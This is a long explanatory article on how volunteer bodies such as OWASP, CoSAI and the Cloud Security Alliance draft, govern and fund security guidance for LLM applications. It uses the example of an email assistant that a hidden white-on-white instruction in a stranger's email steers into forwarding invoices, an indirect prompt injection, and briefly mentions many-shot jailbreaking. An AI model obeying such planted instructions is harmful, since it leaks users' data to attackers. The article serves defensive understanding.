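# How volunteer expert groups write security guidance for AI systems and agree on its terms

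## What the guidance is and why volunteers write it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a piece of text, and companies build LLMs into customer service, programming tools, search and email. Much of the advice on how to do this securely comes from volunteers. Security engineers, AI developers and academics meet in working groups, where they argue over drafts and publish the result for free. These groups usually have a charter and named leads. Their best-known product is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), with editions for 2023, 2025 and 2026. OWASP (2026) describes the latest edition as a guide for developers, architects, security teams and the executives responsible for security.

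### An email assistant and its single channel

Suppose a company sells an email assistant that reads a customer's messages, summarises them and can send replies. This is an LLM application, which means software that sends text to an LLM and uses the output. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers by predicting one token after another. The model keeps no state between interactions, as *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) explains. So each time the customer asks something, the application must gather the relevant text and put it in the context window, the limited length of text the model can process at once.

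Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that window includes system instructions, tools, external data and message history. For the email assistant, the system instructions are the developer's standing orders to summarise new mail, keep replies polite and never reveal a password. The external data are the emails, and the message history is the conversation with the customer so far.

Problems mostly enter through retrieval and cause damage through tools. Retrieval is a search step. When the customer asks about a late delivery, the application finds the emails that seem relevant and copies them into the context window, whoever wrote them. Tools are functions the application runs when the model's output calls for them, such as sending a reply or looking up an address. An agent is an LLM application that can act through tools over several steps with some autonomy.

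Now a stranger sends the customer an email containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to the stranger's address. The application retrieves the email and puts it in the same context window as the developer's instructions. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes a simpler application, which adds the user's input to the system prompt and feeds both to the model as a single command. All of the text is ordinary language, and nothing in the format marks the stranger's line as data. If the assistant forwards the invoices, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection is input that makes a model act against the application developer's intent, though experts dispute how much the term covers. It is indirect when the input arrives in outside material that the model reads.

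Programmers can be misled by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack they already know. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains the difference. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database engine can never interpret that text as an instruction. An LLM has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

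Developers can put markers around the stranger's email and label it untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 survey, rates such markers and labels as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary. Some researchers want to change the model itself. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on two small open models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, each trained once in the usual way and once with system and user text in separate streams. The separate streams lowered the success rate of attacks on nearly every benchmark. This is encouraging, but a lower rate on small research models is not yet a boundary that a product can rely on.

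Developers can still limit the damage. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X. When an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger should not be able to send mail from the customer's account, so the assistant should not be able to send mail while it is processing a stranger's message. But answering strangers' mail is a good part of what the company sells. No vendor can ship a patch that settles this, so each developer has to decide how much of the product to give up. The guidance exists to inform decisions of this kind.

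### Five kinds of document

The documents in circulation look alike and do different jobs. An awareness list answers the question of what to worry about first, and its natural reader is a developer or manager who has not yet thought about the subject. It is short and ranked, and each named risk, or entry, comes with a description, examples and mitigations. The 2026 LLM list runs as follows, in the order that SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives, with the email assistant as illustration:

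1. Prompt injection: a stranger's email steers the assistant.
2. Sensitive information disclosure: a reply gives away confidential data.
3. Excessive agency: the assistant can delete mail although its job needs only drafts.
4. Supply chain risks: the company builds on a model or add-on that someone has tampered with.
5. Data and model poisoning: an attacker corrupts what the model learns from.
6. Unbounded consumption: an attacker floods the assistant with requests and runs up the bill.
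7. Misinformation: a confident false statement goes out to a client.
8. Hidden context exposure: the developer's standing orders leak.
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: the search index behind retrieval is open to manipulation or leaks.
10. Improper output handling: another program runs the model's output unchecked.

Nobody can certify a product against such a list. OWASP confuses matters a little by calling its older list for web applications a "standard awareness document". The lecture slides *Twenty Years of OWASP Top 10*, by Muhammad, Poll and Vranken, describe that list as great for awareness but only a first step, and not a standard.

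A taxonomy sorts attacks, weaknesses or harms into named classes so that analysts and testers can identify what kind of incident they have. An analyst or tester who finds the white-on-white line can file it under a named technique and look up earlier cases. Coverage matters more than rank in a taxonomy. A glossary defines terms for people who write policies or compare documents. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) illustrates the need for one with a hypothetical practitioner who opens ten documents from ten respected bodies and finds ten definitions of "AI risk".

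Checklists help the person approving a launch check whether the team has done what it should. A typical line would be "Has someone reviewed which tools the assistant can call?" A verification standard goes further and serves testers and auditors. It lists verification requirements, which are statements about a system that a tester can mark as met or not met. For the email assistant, one requirement might be that the application sends nothing to a new address until the customer has confirmed that address. A tester can try this and record the outcome, but the term "excessive agency" is too broad to test this way. OWASP's model for such a standard is its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) for web software. Williams and Wichers, in *OWASP Top 10*, recommend the ASVS to organisations and reviewers as a guide on what to verify.

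### The organisations

OWASP is a non-profit foundation founded in 2001, and anyone may join its projects. IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond 'Top 10'* describes how its GenAI Security Project grew from a single LLM list in May 2023 into a body that also issues guides and checklists. OWASP (2026) claims that the project has more than 30,000 members, counted on LinkedIn.

The AI Exchange is a separate OWASP project that covers the security of all kinds of AI systems, not only generative ones. The *AI Exchange Charter* commits its members to building a common taxonomy and glossary, and describes their position as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards".

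The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) started in July 2024 under OASIS, an established standards body. Its founding premier sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal (OASIS Open, 2024). CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* sets out four workstreams, which cover the software supply chain, the changing work of defenders, risk governance and secure design for agents. The risk governance group plans to produce a taxonomy, a checklist and a scorecard.

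The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit founded in 2008, worked on cloud computing before it turned to AI. In December 2023 it formed an AI Safety Initiative with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners, according to Mackie's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Safety Effort* (2023). Its main product is a spreadsheet of control objectives, which are things an organisation should have in place. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) had 243 of them and came with auditing guidelines and a self-assessment questionnaire, so it is closer to a verification standard than to an awareness list. Version 1.1 has 247, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

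MITRE is an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, so its staff are not volunteers, though outsiders contribute to its work. It maintains two taxonomies that the volunteer groups constantly refer to. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies flaws in software and hardware. ATLAS classifies what attackers do to AI systems, by aim and method. MITRE (2023) bases ATLAS on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations. One case in ATLAS, an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, led to losses of over $77 million.

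The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is the official counterpart to all of these. Both the CSA matrix and the 2026 LLM list include mappings to NIST's publications. In April 2026, NIST joined OWASP, CSA, CoSAI and three other bodies in MOSAIC, a loose arrangement for coordinating their guidance.

### Why the work fell to volunteers

OWASP had done this once before, in January 2003, when it published a list of the ten most critical security problems in web applications. Jeff Williams complained in the announcement that organisations spent heavily on securing the network and forgot about the applications. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, dates the first web list to 2001 in his O'Reilly book chapter *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, but sources from the time show that it came out in 2003. The press release, *OWASP Identifies Ten Most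 Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities* (Williams, 2003), went to a mailing list on Sunday 12 January and announced a new report for the next morning. *Open Source Group Issues Top Ten Web Vulnerabilities* (Webster, 2003) carried the news that Tuesday. Wilson was probably thinking of the founding of OWASP itself.

OWASP admitted in its notes to the 2004 edition of the web list that experts did not agree on what "web application security" included, and that there were no reliable statistics on the problems. So the group used its judgement, looking for categories whose flaws were closely related, could be countered in similar ways and were common in typical applications. It declined to rank the ten because it saw almost no way to tell which carried the most risk overall. The list was open to argument, but it gave developers something to read.

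Williams's press release described OWASP as "staffed entirely by volunteer experts", but relying on volunteers caused problems from early on. In an account that Veracode published, OWASP's founder recalls that material came in very fast and that its quality was, to put it politely, "variable". He also disliked seeing general security people crowd out developers, whom OWASP had set out to help. He stepped aside in 2005.

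Twenty years after the first web list, LLMs created a similar gap. In the spring of 2023, Wilson began looking for work on their vulnerabilities and found a fair amount of research on AI security in general but "very little organized research about LLMs". He used ChatGPT to summarise the papers and blog posts he could find, then gave it some entries from the web list and had it draft a Top 10 for LLMs in the same format. He sent the draft to Williams without mentioning how he had made it, and Williams encouraged him to continue. The LLM list therefore copies the web list's format directly, and a large group of volunteers then wrote its content and voted on it.

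Wilson and OWASP both describe scattered resources with no unified one, but neither is a neutral source, since Wilson's own project went on to fill that gap. The slow pace of formal standards is easier to check. Work on ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on security threats to AI systems, began in 2022, before most of the public had heard of ChatGPT. *AI security standard 27090*, an undated blog post from ISO27001security, reports that the standard is at the final-draft stage and will "hopefully" be published within the year. The LLM list went from Wilson's first reading to a published edition within 2023. Scott Clinton, who co-chairs the GenAI Security Project, told IT Brew that company boards were not willing to wait for AI, so their security teams had to secure it now.

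Wilson could not find enough organised guidance in 2023, but volunteers then wrote it so quickly that by 2026 the founders of MOSAIC were worried that there was too much of it and that the documents conflicted.

### Guidance, standards and law

A developer who ignores voluntary guidance breaks no rule, and a working group can publish it when its members are satisfied and revise it the following year. The guidance can still put pressure on developers through their customers. In the 2003 press release, Stephen Christey, who edited MITRE's catalogue of known vulnerabilities, said the web list gave buyers a way to ask vendors to meet minimum expectations and to see which vendors fell short.

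A recognised body produces a formal standard through fixed stages of drafting, comment and approval. Examples include ISO standards and TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI from the European standards institute ETSI. David C ties his advice on prompt injection to TS 104 223. The process is slow because many parties have to agree, but their agreement also gives the standard its authority. Following a formal standard is usually voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

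Law is compulsory, and the European Union's AI Act is the main example here. The Act states duties in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, companies that follow the standard can presume they meet the corresponding duties.

Volunteers can contribute text to formal standards. By OWASP's own count, its AI Exchange has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and 50 to the security standard for the AI Act. In February 2025, the Exchange's founder, van der Veer, told OWASP's board that the working group had approved the AI Act standard and that the Commission and the EU countries were consulting on it (*OWASP's role in standardization*, 2025). More than a year later, the Exchange still described that standard as a draft.

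## Who takes part, who decides and who pays

Joining the OWASP GenAI Security Project takes little more than an account on Slack, the workplace chat service. A new volunteer asks for access to OWASP's Slack workspace, picks a channel and offers help to whoever leads the work there. Volunteers need not belong to OWASP or sign a contributor agreement, and the project's *Becoming a Project Contributor* says they can "lurk and learn for a while". They draft in Google Docs and on GitHub, a site for sharing and editing files. The project also holds an open video call every other Wednesday at nine in the morning, Pacific time (OWASP GenAI Security Project newsletter, 2025), which is past midnight in Tokyo.

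Almost everything known about how these groups organise themselves comes from their own rules, announcements and contributor lists. These records are good evidence of who is allowed to make decisions, but less so of who makes them in practice.

### From contributor to board

The OWASP GenAI Security Project borrowed its governance rules from an open-source software model in which people earn authority through sustained work. *Project Governance* sets no entry requirements for users and contributors, and places initiative leads above them. An initiative is a piece of work with its own goals and team, and the Top 10 for LLM Applications is now one of several. Anyone can propose a new initiative in a page or two, but the proposal must include a version that costs nothing. A core team reviews the proposal, normally within four weeks, and then votes on it with the project's board. The core team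 also runs the project day to day, while the board approves budgets and settles disputes.

The project makes most decisions by lazy consensus, without a vote. A proposed change goes through if nobody has objected after at least 72 hours. If people object and cannot agree, the question goes to the initiative lead, then the core team and finally the board. Strategic and legal questions require a formal vote. Everyone may give an opinion on these, but only initiative leads, core team members and board members have binding votes. The rules include nothing about the polls in which volunteers choose and rank the entries of the list.

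Ordinary contributors have no binding vote on who leads. The sitting board and the core team elect new board members. The board appoints the core team, except for people who join it by getting an initiative approved. The board can also rewrite the governance rules on its own. Contributors who dislike the leadership can argue for changes, do enough work to join it, or leave.

The OWASP Foundation, the parent body, is more democratic. Its members elect a seven-person Global Board for two-year terms, separate from the project's own board. The Global Board also has some power over the project, though the charters may not show exactly how decisions are made. In early 2025 OWASP's own officials disagreed on the procedure. Springett, then vice chair of the Global Board, asked the Foundation's project committee in *Flagship status for two AI projects* (2025) to consider the LLM list and the AI Exchange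 for flagship status, OWASP's most prestigious label. Björn Kimminich replied for the committee that this was a matter for the board alone, because "strategic or political factors" could be in play that the committee knew too little about. Springett pointed out that the committee's charter gave it the job of evaluating such requests, suggested changing the charter if that was wrong, and said he would bring a motion himself. By April the GenAI project was calling itself a flagship.

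### The jobs on the core team

In 2024 the OWASP GenAI Security Project published the names of the 16 people who would run the second version of the LLM list. Ten of them had a specific job:

- Steve Wilson led the project and Ads Dawson led the list itself.
- Sandy Dunn was responsible for a checklist for chief information security officers.
- Emmanuel Guilherme worked out how to gather data, and Andy Smith collected feedback.
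- John Sotiropoulos was in charge of standards, which meant dealing with the bodies that write them.
- Talesh Seeparsan handled localisation, which covers translation, and Jason Ross style and publishing.
- Scott Clinton approached industry and Aubrey King dealt with the press.

The other six, Leon Derczynski, Rachit S., Eugene Neelou, Ken Huang, Itamar Golan and Leonardo Kenji Shikida, appeared simply as experts.

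Four of the ten jobs (localisation, publishing, industry outreach and public relations) exist to get the list to readers, which helps explain how a volunteer document reached company boards so quickly. The data job also matters because the first edition had relied on expert opinion, and Wilson had promised to bring in more data from real breaches.

Some of these people also work for the neighbouring groups. Huang co-chairs a working group at the Cloud Security Alliance. Sotiropoulos and Dunn are listed as contributors to the OWASP AI Exchange, Sotiropoulos as a former liaison to several institutes and Dunn as an early community manager. This overlap makes coordination easier, but it also means that agreement between two groups' documents may reflect the opinion of one person who worked on both.

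### What the membership figures count

Wilson expected ten or fifteen people to care about the subject. When he spoke to ReversingLabs in 2023, during an eight-week effort to write the first version, 260 had signed up to his expert group. He was already worried about getting that many people to agree on ten items.

The later figures are much larger, but they count different things. OWASP (2024) reported over 500 experts, more than 5,500 community members and over 110 supporting companies. Three months later, in the thread about flagship status, Clinton put the total community above 10,000, counting Slack, LinkedIn and the newsletter, so someone who uses all three may well appear three times. In April 2025 IT Brew reported over 600 contributing experts from more than 18 countries. In September 2026 OWASP announced a figure of 30,000, which counts only LinkedIn, where people can join with a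 click.

The audience grew about fivefold in two years, if "member" meant roughly the same thing throughout, but the group doing the work seems to have grown far less. OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition credits "hundreds" of AI security experts, about as many as the project claimed in 2024. It does not give the number who voted or who wrote more than a comment. Each document lists contributors by name, but a listed contributor could have written an entry or only fixed a sentence.

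The AI Exchange's list of contributors is more useful than the figure of 30,000. It names 83 people from 25 countries and in most cases records what each one did. Disesdi Susanna Cox wrote about federated learning and testing, among other things, and Zoe Braiterman made "many markdown improvements", which means formatting. Seventeen of the 83 reviewed the security standard for the EU's AI Act in the summer of 2026. The CSA's figure from 2023 is more like OWASP's. Mackie reported more than 1,500 "expert participants" in the CSA's four AI research groups on the day the CSA announced them, before they could have produced much.

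### What sponsors pay for

The LLM list began with volunteers' time and whatever resources the OWASP Foundation could spare. In November 2024 the project announced the 2025 edition and a sponsorship programme in the same press release. The first eleven sponsors ranged from Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, to AI security specialists such as Lakera and PromptArmor. All eleven sell security products or services. Nine more sponsors joined in spring 2025, including Trend Micro and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok (OWASP GenAI Security Project, *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Announces Nine New Sponsors*, 2025). Four more joined with the 2026 edition.

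Sponsorship has two tiers, gold and silver, with prices that depend on the size of the company. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Sponsorship Comittment* lists annual fees of $35,000 for gold and $15,000 for silver for companies with more than 1,000 employees, and $22,500 and $7,500 for startups with less than $30 million in venture funding. If all 24 companies in those three announcements paid such fees, the project would receive between $180,000 and $840,000 a year, a large sum for a volunteer group.

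Sponsors mainly get publicity for their money. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Become A Sponsor* offers them a logo on the website and in every document, badges for their own marketing, joint webinars and discounts on events. Trend Micro used its gold sponsorship in its marketing as proof of its "unwavering commitment to advancing AI security" (Trend Micro's *Top 10 for LLM & Gen AI Project Ranked by OWASP*). The money goes to operations, outreach, education and research, including data collection. Sponsors may therefore help pay for evidence that later affects the Top 10 ranking.

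The project promises that sponsorship "does not impact project governance, which remains open and unbiased". Its governance rules are consistent with this promise, since they give sponsors no seat, no vote and no right to review drafts. The project chose this arrangement, as OWASP projects are free to sell sponsors more than publicity. One example is SAMM, OWASP's model for assessing how well an organisation builds secure software. *Enhance Your Brand’s Commitment to Security by Sponsoring SAMM* offers companies that fund a team member's time a "significant say" in what that person works on.

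The GenAI project's rules contain no conflict-of-interest clause. A sponsor's employee can become an initiative lead or a board member like anyone else, and the rules don't require that person to declare an employer or sit out a vote. Golan, one of the six experts on the 2024 core team, was also the chief executive of Prompt Security, which became a founding sponsor that November. He said then that his company had supported the project from the start. Companies can also help without paying a fee. OWASP's *Donors and Project Sponsors* says that a large group of supporting organisations lends "resources, personnel and time". A company that lends people to write the text is surely better placed to influence it than one that pays to display its logo.

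### The conflict of interest

Vendors help to write the list, pay for its upkeep and sell products to the people who read it. PromptArmor said in 2024 that it was sponsoring the project and contributing threat intelligence. A vice president for one of the AI security products at Palo Alto Networks, another sponsor, said in 2026 that the company was proud to contribute to the list. Wilson was chief product officer at Contrast Security, a security vendor, when he started the project. He is now on the project's board and is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another vendor.

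The OWASP GenAI Security Project also helps buyers find products. The *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Charter* lists maintaining a catalogue of security tools, updated every quarter, among the project's tasks, and the project presented an expanded version alongside the 2026 list. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, observed that excessive agency now ranked third and said that this "tells enterprises where to start". A company that sells protection against a risk benefits financially when that risk ranks high.

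Commercial interests can bias the guidance without anyone cheating or breaking a rule. Engineers at a company that sells filters for malicious prompts work with such prompts all day, and may sincerely believe that these are the biggest problem in the field. Their employer may also pay them to join the Wednesday call, while a developer at a small company has to find the time in the evening. The advice on mitigations is probably more exposed to this bias than the ranking. For the email assistant, the NCSC advised removing the ability to send mail while the model reads a stranger's message. No vendor earns anything when a customer leaves out a feature, so fewer people have a reason to spend time arguing for that kind of advice.

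Clinton answers that sponsorship lets the project go on providing "open and neutral resources", and there are good arguments for his view. Outsiders can read proposals and object. The sponsors compete with one another, so a company that promotes the risk it favours has to persuade its rivals. The documents carry a Creative Commons licence that allows anyone to copy, change and republish them with credit. Vendors also see attacks on many customers' systems, which hardly any academic or individual developer does, so a list written without them would be freer of commercial influence but probably less well informed.

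The argument about field data seems the strongest of these. Competition among vendors protects against one company promoting its favourite topic, but not against a bias they all share, such as a preference for risks that a product can address. The licence allows a rival list, but most readers want the one with the OWASP name. Even the field data has a weakness, since a product records only the attacks it was built to detect.

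The project could settle much of this by publishing its ballots with each voter's employer and role. Anyone could then recompute the ranking without the sponsors, or without any vendors. If the order barely changed, there would be little reason to worry about their influence on the ranks. For the mitigations, the drafting history would be more useful, because it would show who proposed or removed each piece of advice. Incident data can also test the ranking, and the 2026 edition used some, but the test is independent only if the data comes from outside the vendors' own products. The published rules and announcements contain no case of a sponsor buying an entry or a rank, but one would not expect such a case to appear there.

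### Who decides in the other groups

The rules at CoSAI explicitly give decision-making power to the companies that pay. Each sponsor may appoint one voting member to the governing board, and OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022) forbid the board to delegate its approval of official releases. A technical steering committee below the board oversees the workstreams. CoSAI (2024) lets every premier and founding sponsor name one member of that committee. People from outside the sponsors get at least two seats but no more than one per workstream, and the board picks them. The committee must choose one of these outsiders to represent it on the board, so that no company has two votes there. CoSAI names staff of Google and Cisco as chairs of the board, and staff of IBM and Anthropic as chairs of the committee.

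Anyone may contribute to a CoSAI workstream for free after signing a licence agreement, and a workstream's leader need not work for a sponsor. Everyday changes go through by lazy consensus, with at least seven working days for comments on major ones. For a finished document, the contributors have to agree on it, then the steering committee votes, and then it goes to the board. Most of the people whose approval it needs represent companies that pay. Committee members who miss two meetings in a row without notice or a substitute lose their vote until they have attended two in a row.

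The sponsors also control what CoSAI works on. Its founding charter, CoSAI (2024), excludes misinformation, hallucinations, bias and hateful content, whereas OWASP's list includes misinformation at number seven. Under the OASIS rules, the board can clarify or narrow that scope but cannot widen it. The simpler explanation for the exclusions is that security specialists tend to see content as another department's responsibility, and the charter groups all of these topics under "content safety". A more cynical explanation is that companies that develop large models prefer not to host a discussion of their models' errors.

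The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) gives more power to paid staff. A research analyst employed by CSA leads an AI working group together with volunteer co-chairs, and anyone is invited to join, even as "a fly on the wall". Volunteers do the writing, but CSA controls how a project starts and finishes. According to *CSA Research Lifecycle*, new ideas go to a working group or to CSA's executives, and CSA's advisory groups approve the charter and the plan. After the working group, the advisory councils and the public have commented on a draft, it goes through a final internal review before release (*CSA Announces the Newly Created Research Lifecycle*). CSA describes its research as vendor-neutral and driven by consensus. It also directs companies that want "a seat at the forefront of AI safety best practices" to its sales address.

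The AI Exchange has the fewest formal rules. Anyone can suggest an edit on GitHub, but the authors talk in a closed Slack channel that newcomers have to apply to join. The leadership team has three members: Rob van der Veer, who founded the project and works for the consultancy Software Improvement Group; Aruneesh Salhotra of Zenjin AI; and Behnaz Karimi of Accenture. The OWASP charter for the Exchange sets out a purpose, a scope and a roadmap but no voting procedure, so presumably these three make the final decisions. The text is in the public domain, and users do not have to credit it.

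Sponsors of the Exchange can "participate in the development of global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations", according to the OWASP AI Exchange. Since anyone can contribute, it is hard to tell what this benefit adds. The Exchange has one safeguard that the GenAI project's governance rules lack. Contributors may not promote commercial tools, and if they refer to a tool or article with which they have a connection, they should say so when they submit the change. This rule covers only what contributors cite, so an engineer can write up a risk that an employer's product addresses without disclosing the connection, as long as the text doesn't name the product.

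## From a proposed risk to a published text

A risk reaches the OWASP list only after volunteers have written it up, defended it against rival proposals and voted for it. They did much of this publicly for the 2025 edition, and the project's newsletters, meeting summaries and GitHub files are detailed enough to follow the work almost week by week. These records, like the charters and rules, come from the group itself. The only independent study relevant to the drafting is about people who write security advice for the general public.

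### The first edition

Wilson admits in his O'Reilly chapter that the draft he showed to Jeff Williams was "primarily machine generated". OWASP created a GitHub repository for the project on 16 May 2023, and the volunteers started work on their eight-week plan.

ReversingLabs published the draft as it stood during those weeks. The draft's ten items were prompt injection, data leakage, inadequate sandboxing, unauthorised code execution, server-side request forgery, overreliance on the model's output, inadequate alignment, insufficient access controls, improper error handling and training data poisoning. Server-side request forgery means tricking a server into fetching something the attacker could not reach directly. ReversingLabs noticed that this item, along with data leakage and access controls, resembled entries in OWASP's older lists. The resemblance would be expected if the draft was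 still close to Wilson's original, which copied the web list's format.

Only four of the ten risks in the early draft had their own entry in the published edition: prompt injection, training data poisoning, overreliance, and data leakage, which was renamed sensitive information disclosure. Within about three months, a few hundred volunteers had dropped the others or folded them into broader entries. They added supply chain vulnerabilities, insecure plugin design and excessive agency, all of which arise from what developers build around a model. OWASP (2023) explained that the list examines what familiar vulnerabilities mean in LLM applications rather than simply repeating them. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, the first edition came out in August and a significant update, version 1.1, in October.

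### The timetable for the second

Work on the next edition began with a kickoff meeting on 1 February 2024, summarised in OWASP's *LLM Top 10 Bi-Weekly Project Meetings*, and a survey of people who used version 1.1. The project then published a timetable that ended with the edition's release on 1 October. The planned schedule is shown below beside what actually happened.

| Stage | Planned for 2024 | What happened |
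|---|---|---|
| Vote on existing entries | 15–30 April | Complete by the July newsletter |
| Call for new entries | 15 May–15 June | 34 candidates by mid-June |
| Vote on new entries | 16–30 June | Voting opened on 16 June |
| Merging and down-selection | 15 July–1 August | 13 entries left in September, with a merger of two under way |
| Data analysis and ranking vote | 1 August–1 September | Final ballot closed on 15 October |
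| Clean-up of entries | 1–15 September | Feedback on drafts until 4 October, more editing until late October |
| Layout and preparation for launch | 15–30 September | Release candidate out by 6 November |
| Publication | 1 October | 17 November |

OWASP announced the edition 47 days late, on 17 November, in a post with a press dateline of 19 November. In September, OWASP (2024) had told newsletter readers about "a small bump" of roughly four weeks. Almost all of the delay built up before the final ballot closed, 44 days behind schedule. Layout and publicity then took the volunteers 33 days, compared with the 30 planned. Writing and merging the entries seems to have been slower than anyone expected.

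At the same time, OWASP ran a separate effort to collect incident data. Its *Call for Data! Contribute Now to the Top 10 for LLM 2.0* (2024) asked for datasets by 30 June and promised a final release in October, without giving a day.

### Thirty-four candidates

To propose a risk, contributors wrote a file and submitted it to the repository. From 19 to 25 May 2024, for example, they submitted at least twelve new candidates, many with the author's name in the file name. Ads Dawson, who led the list, wrote six of them, Vaibhav Malik wrote three, and Wilson, Ken Huang and Markus Hupfauer wrote one each.

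Dawson also did nearly all of the merging, which on GitHub means accepting a change into the shared files. According to OWASP's log, he merged his own candidate on insecure design 36 seconds after creating a separate branch for it, too soon for anyone to have reviewed the text on GitHub. Huang's candidate on unauthorised access went through four merges in about a day, but the notes on them concern the file extension, the references and other minor fixes. At this stage the project checked that files were correctly prepared and left voters to judge the merits of the candidates.

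OWASP (2024) presented all 34 candidates in the June newsletter. Three were rewrites of existing entries, on prompt injection, supply chain vulnerabilities and overreliance. The person who proposed the overreliance rewrite argued that hallucinations deserved their own entry because overreliance does not cause them. The other 31 were proposals for new entries, though one had the same name as an existing entry, sensitive information disclosure.

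An open call helps find gaps because anyone who has seen an unusual attack can raise it, but it also lets in overlapping and less relevant proposals. Wilson and Dawson, the two people in charge, wrote up much the same problem. Wilson proposed an entry on resource exhaustion, and two days later Dawson merged his own on unrestricted resource consumption. Five other candidates dealt with criminals' own use of AI, for example to make deepfakes or imitate voices on the telephone, which the company with the email assistant can do little to prevent by improving its software.

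The early draft of 2023 had separate items for improper error handling, access control and alignment, but they were no longer separate items by publication. Volunteers proposed versions of all three again in 2024, and none got an entry. People can propose a rejected topic again for every edition, and someone has to read the proposal each time.

Krishna Sankar, who edited the newsletter, asked readers whether the Top 10 should become a Top 20 or even a Top 40. He also quoted Sandy Dunn, of the core team, as saying "we're all speed reading". That is a problem when people are voting on 34 candidates. Careful voters would have read every draft, but many probably went by the titles and one-line summaries. Such a vote can show which topics people recognise as important, but it is much less likely to reveal that a description is wrong or that a mitigation does not work.

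### The largest cut

In July, OWASP (2024) published the results of the first round, with links to the raw votes and Wilson's summary slides. Sankar wrote in the newsletter that prompt injection had very high priority, as expected, and that agents and attacks on system prompts had risen in importance. Voters also favoured retrieval. He took this as a sign that the security of generative AI was separating from that of older machine learning and web applications.

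The volunteers now had 10 old entries and 31 proposed new ones, 41 in all, some of them overlapping. By September there were 13, two of which were then merged. The final ballot offered 12 candidates for 10 places, so it could remove only two. Most of the selection had therefore taken place between the two votes, in the stage the project calls merging and down-selection.

This stage was less public than either vote, but it wasn't secret. The core team recorded its discussion and shared the video and slides, volunteers argued in a Slack channel, and Sankar circulated his own proposal for combining the candidates. He wanted to spread the two candidates on system prompts across three existing entries, but the topic ended up with its own entry. Someone has to merge candidates, because voters who judge them one at a time cannot remove duplicates. The two proposals on resource use became a single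 entry, unbounded consumption, which surely helped readers. But after a merge, a candidate's author may find a few sentences of it under another heading and be unable to tell whether the proposal was accepted.

Sankar had written one of the candidates in the final round, on retrieval. In the September issue of the newsletter, which he edited, he asked readers to comment on it and later to vote for it, "to make sure it gets the recognition it deserves". He was open about his interest, calling this a shameless plug, but the people who wrote the other candidates did not edit the newsletter.

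OWASP (2024) sent out the final ballot in October and invited readers to choose their ten. On 9 October, six days before voting closed, a project meeting was still discussing how to redefine prompt injection, so voters were choosing topics whose text could still change. The plan had also scheduled the clean-up for after the vote. This order is sensible because nobody wastes time polishing an entry that loses, but it means that no vote covers the final wording that developers read.

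Comments and editing protect the wording of the entries. The team finalised the entries at a meeting on 23 October, and OWASP's *Meeting November 6 2024 Deepfake Guidance, Solutions Landscape And More* (2024) describes a discussion of the release candidate, a nearly final version for readers to check. The feedback it mentions concerned errors and formatting. Readers can hardly be expected to offer more two weeks before publication, when objections to the basic idea of an entry would be unwelcome.

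In comments that OWASP (2024) collected for the November newsletter, Wilson said that the description was the most important thing for the writers to get right, because people need to understand why a risk should concern them. Once they do, they can look for further resources themselves. This suits an awareness list, but it makes mitigations a lower priority. The developer of the email assistant should understand the white-on-white instruction after reading the list, but may need to look elsewhere for detailed help with it.

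### The issue tracker

Between editions, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, which is a numbered post with its own discussion thread. OWASP invites readers to do this or to send a pull request with the change already made. Issues are then labelled by type. "Enhancement" covers changes and additions to the list, such as clarifications or examples, and "bug" covers factual inaccuracies, dead links and typos. "Extension" covers material outside the list, such as cheat-sheets or deliberately vulnerable practice applications. Other labels identify the affected entry, diagram, website or PDF, and one marks topics for the next edition.

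In mid-2024 the first page of open issues on OWASP's tracker contained 23 posts, of which many asked for more material:

- Issue 288 proposed canary tokens as a defence against prompt injection. These are unique strings that a developer hides in the system prompt, so that their appearance in an answer reveals a leak.
- Issue 264 wanted two attacks on cloud hardware in the supply chain entry, and cited a catalogued vulnerability in support.
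- Issue 281 asked for an explicit mention of many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the prompt with made-up examples of a model misbehaving.
- Issue 199 suggested adding human review to the advice on overreliance.
- Issue 244 asked the project to add definitions of its terms. It dated from November 2023 and was still open.

Going by their titles, none of the 23 proposed dropping an entry or deleting a piece of advice. The tracker works well for specific complaints, such as one about a single bullet, which are easy to state and check, but it is a poor place to argue that a whole entry is unnecessary. Such an argument has no natural label, and anyone who makes it can expect opposition from everyone who worked on the entry.

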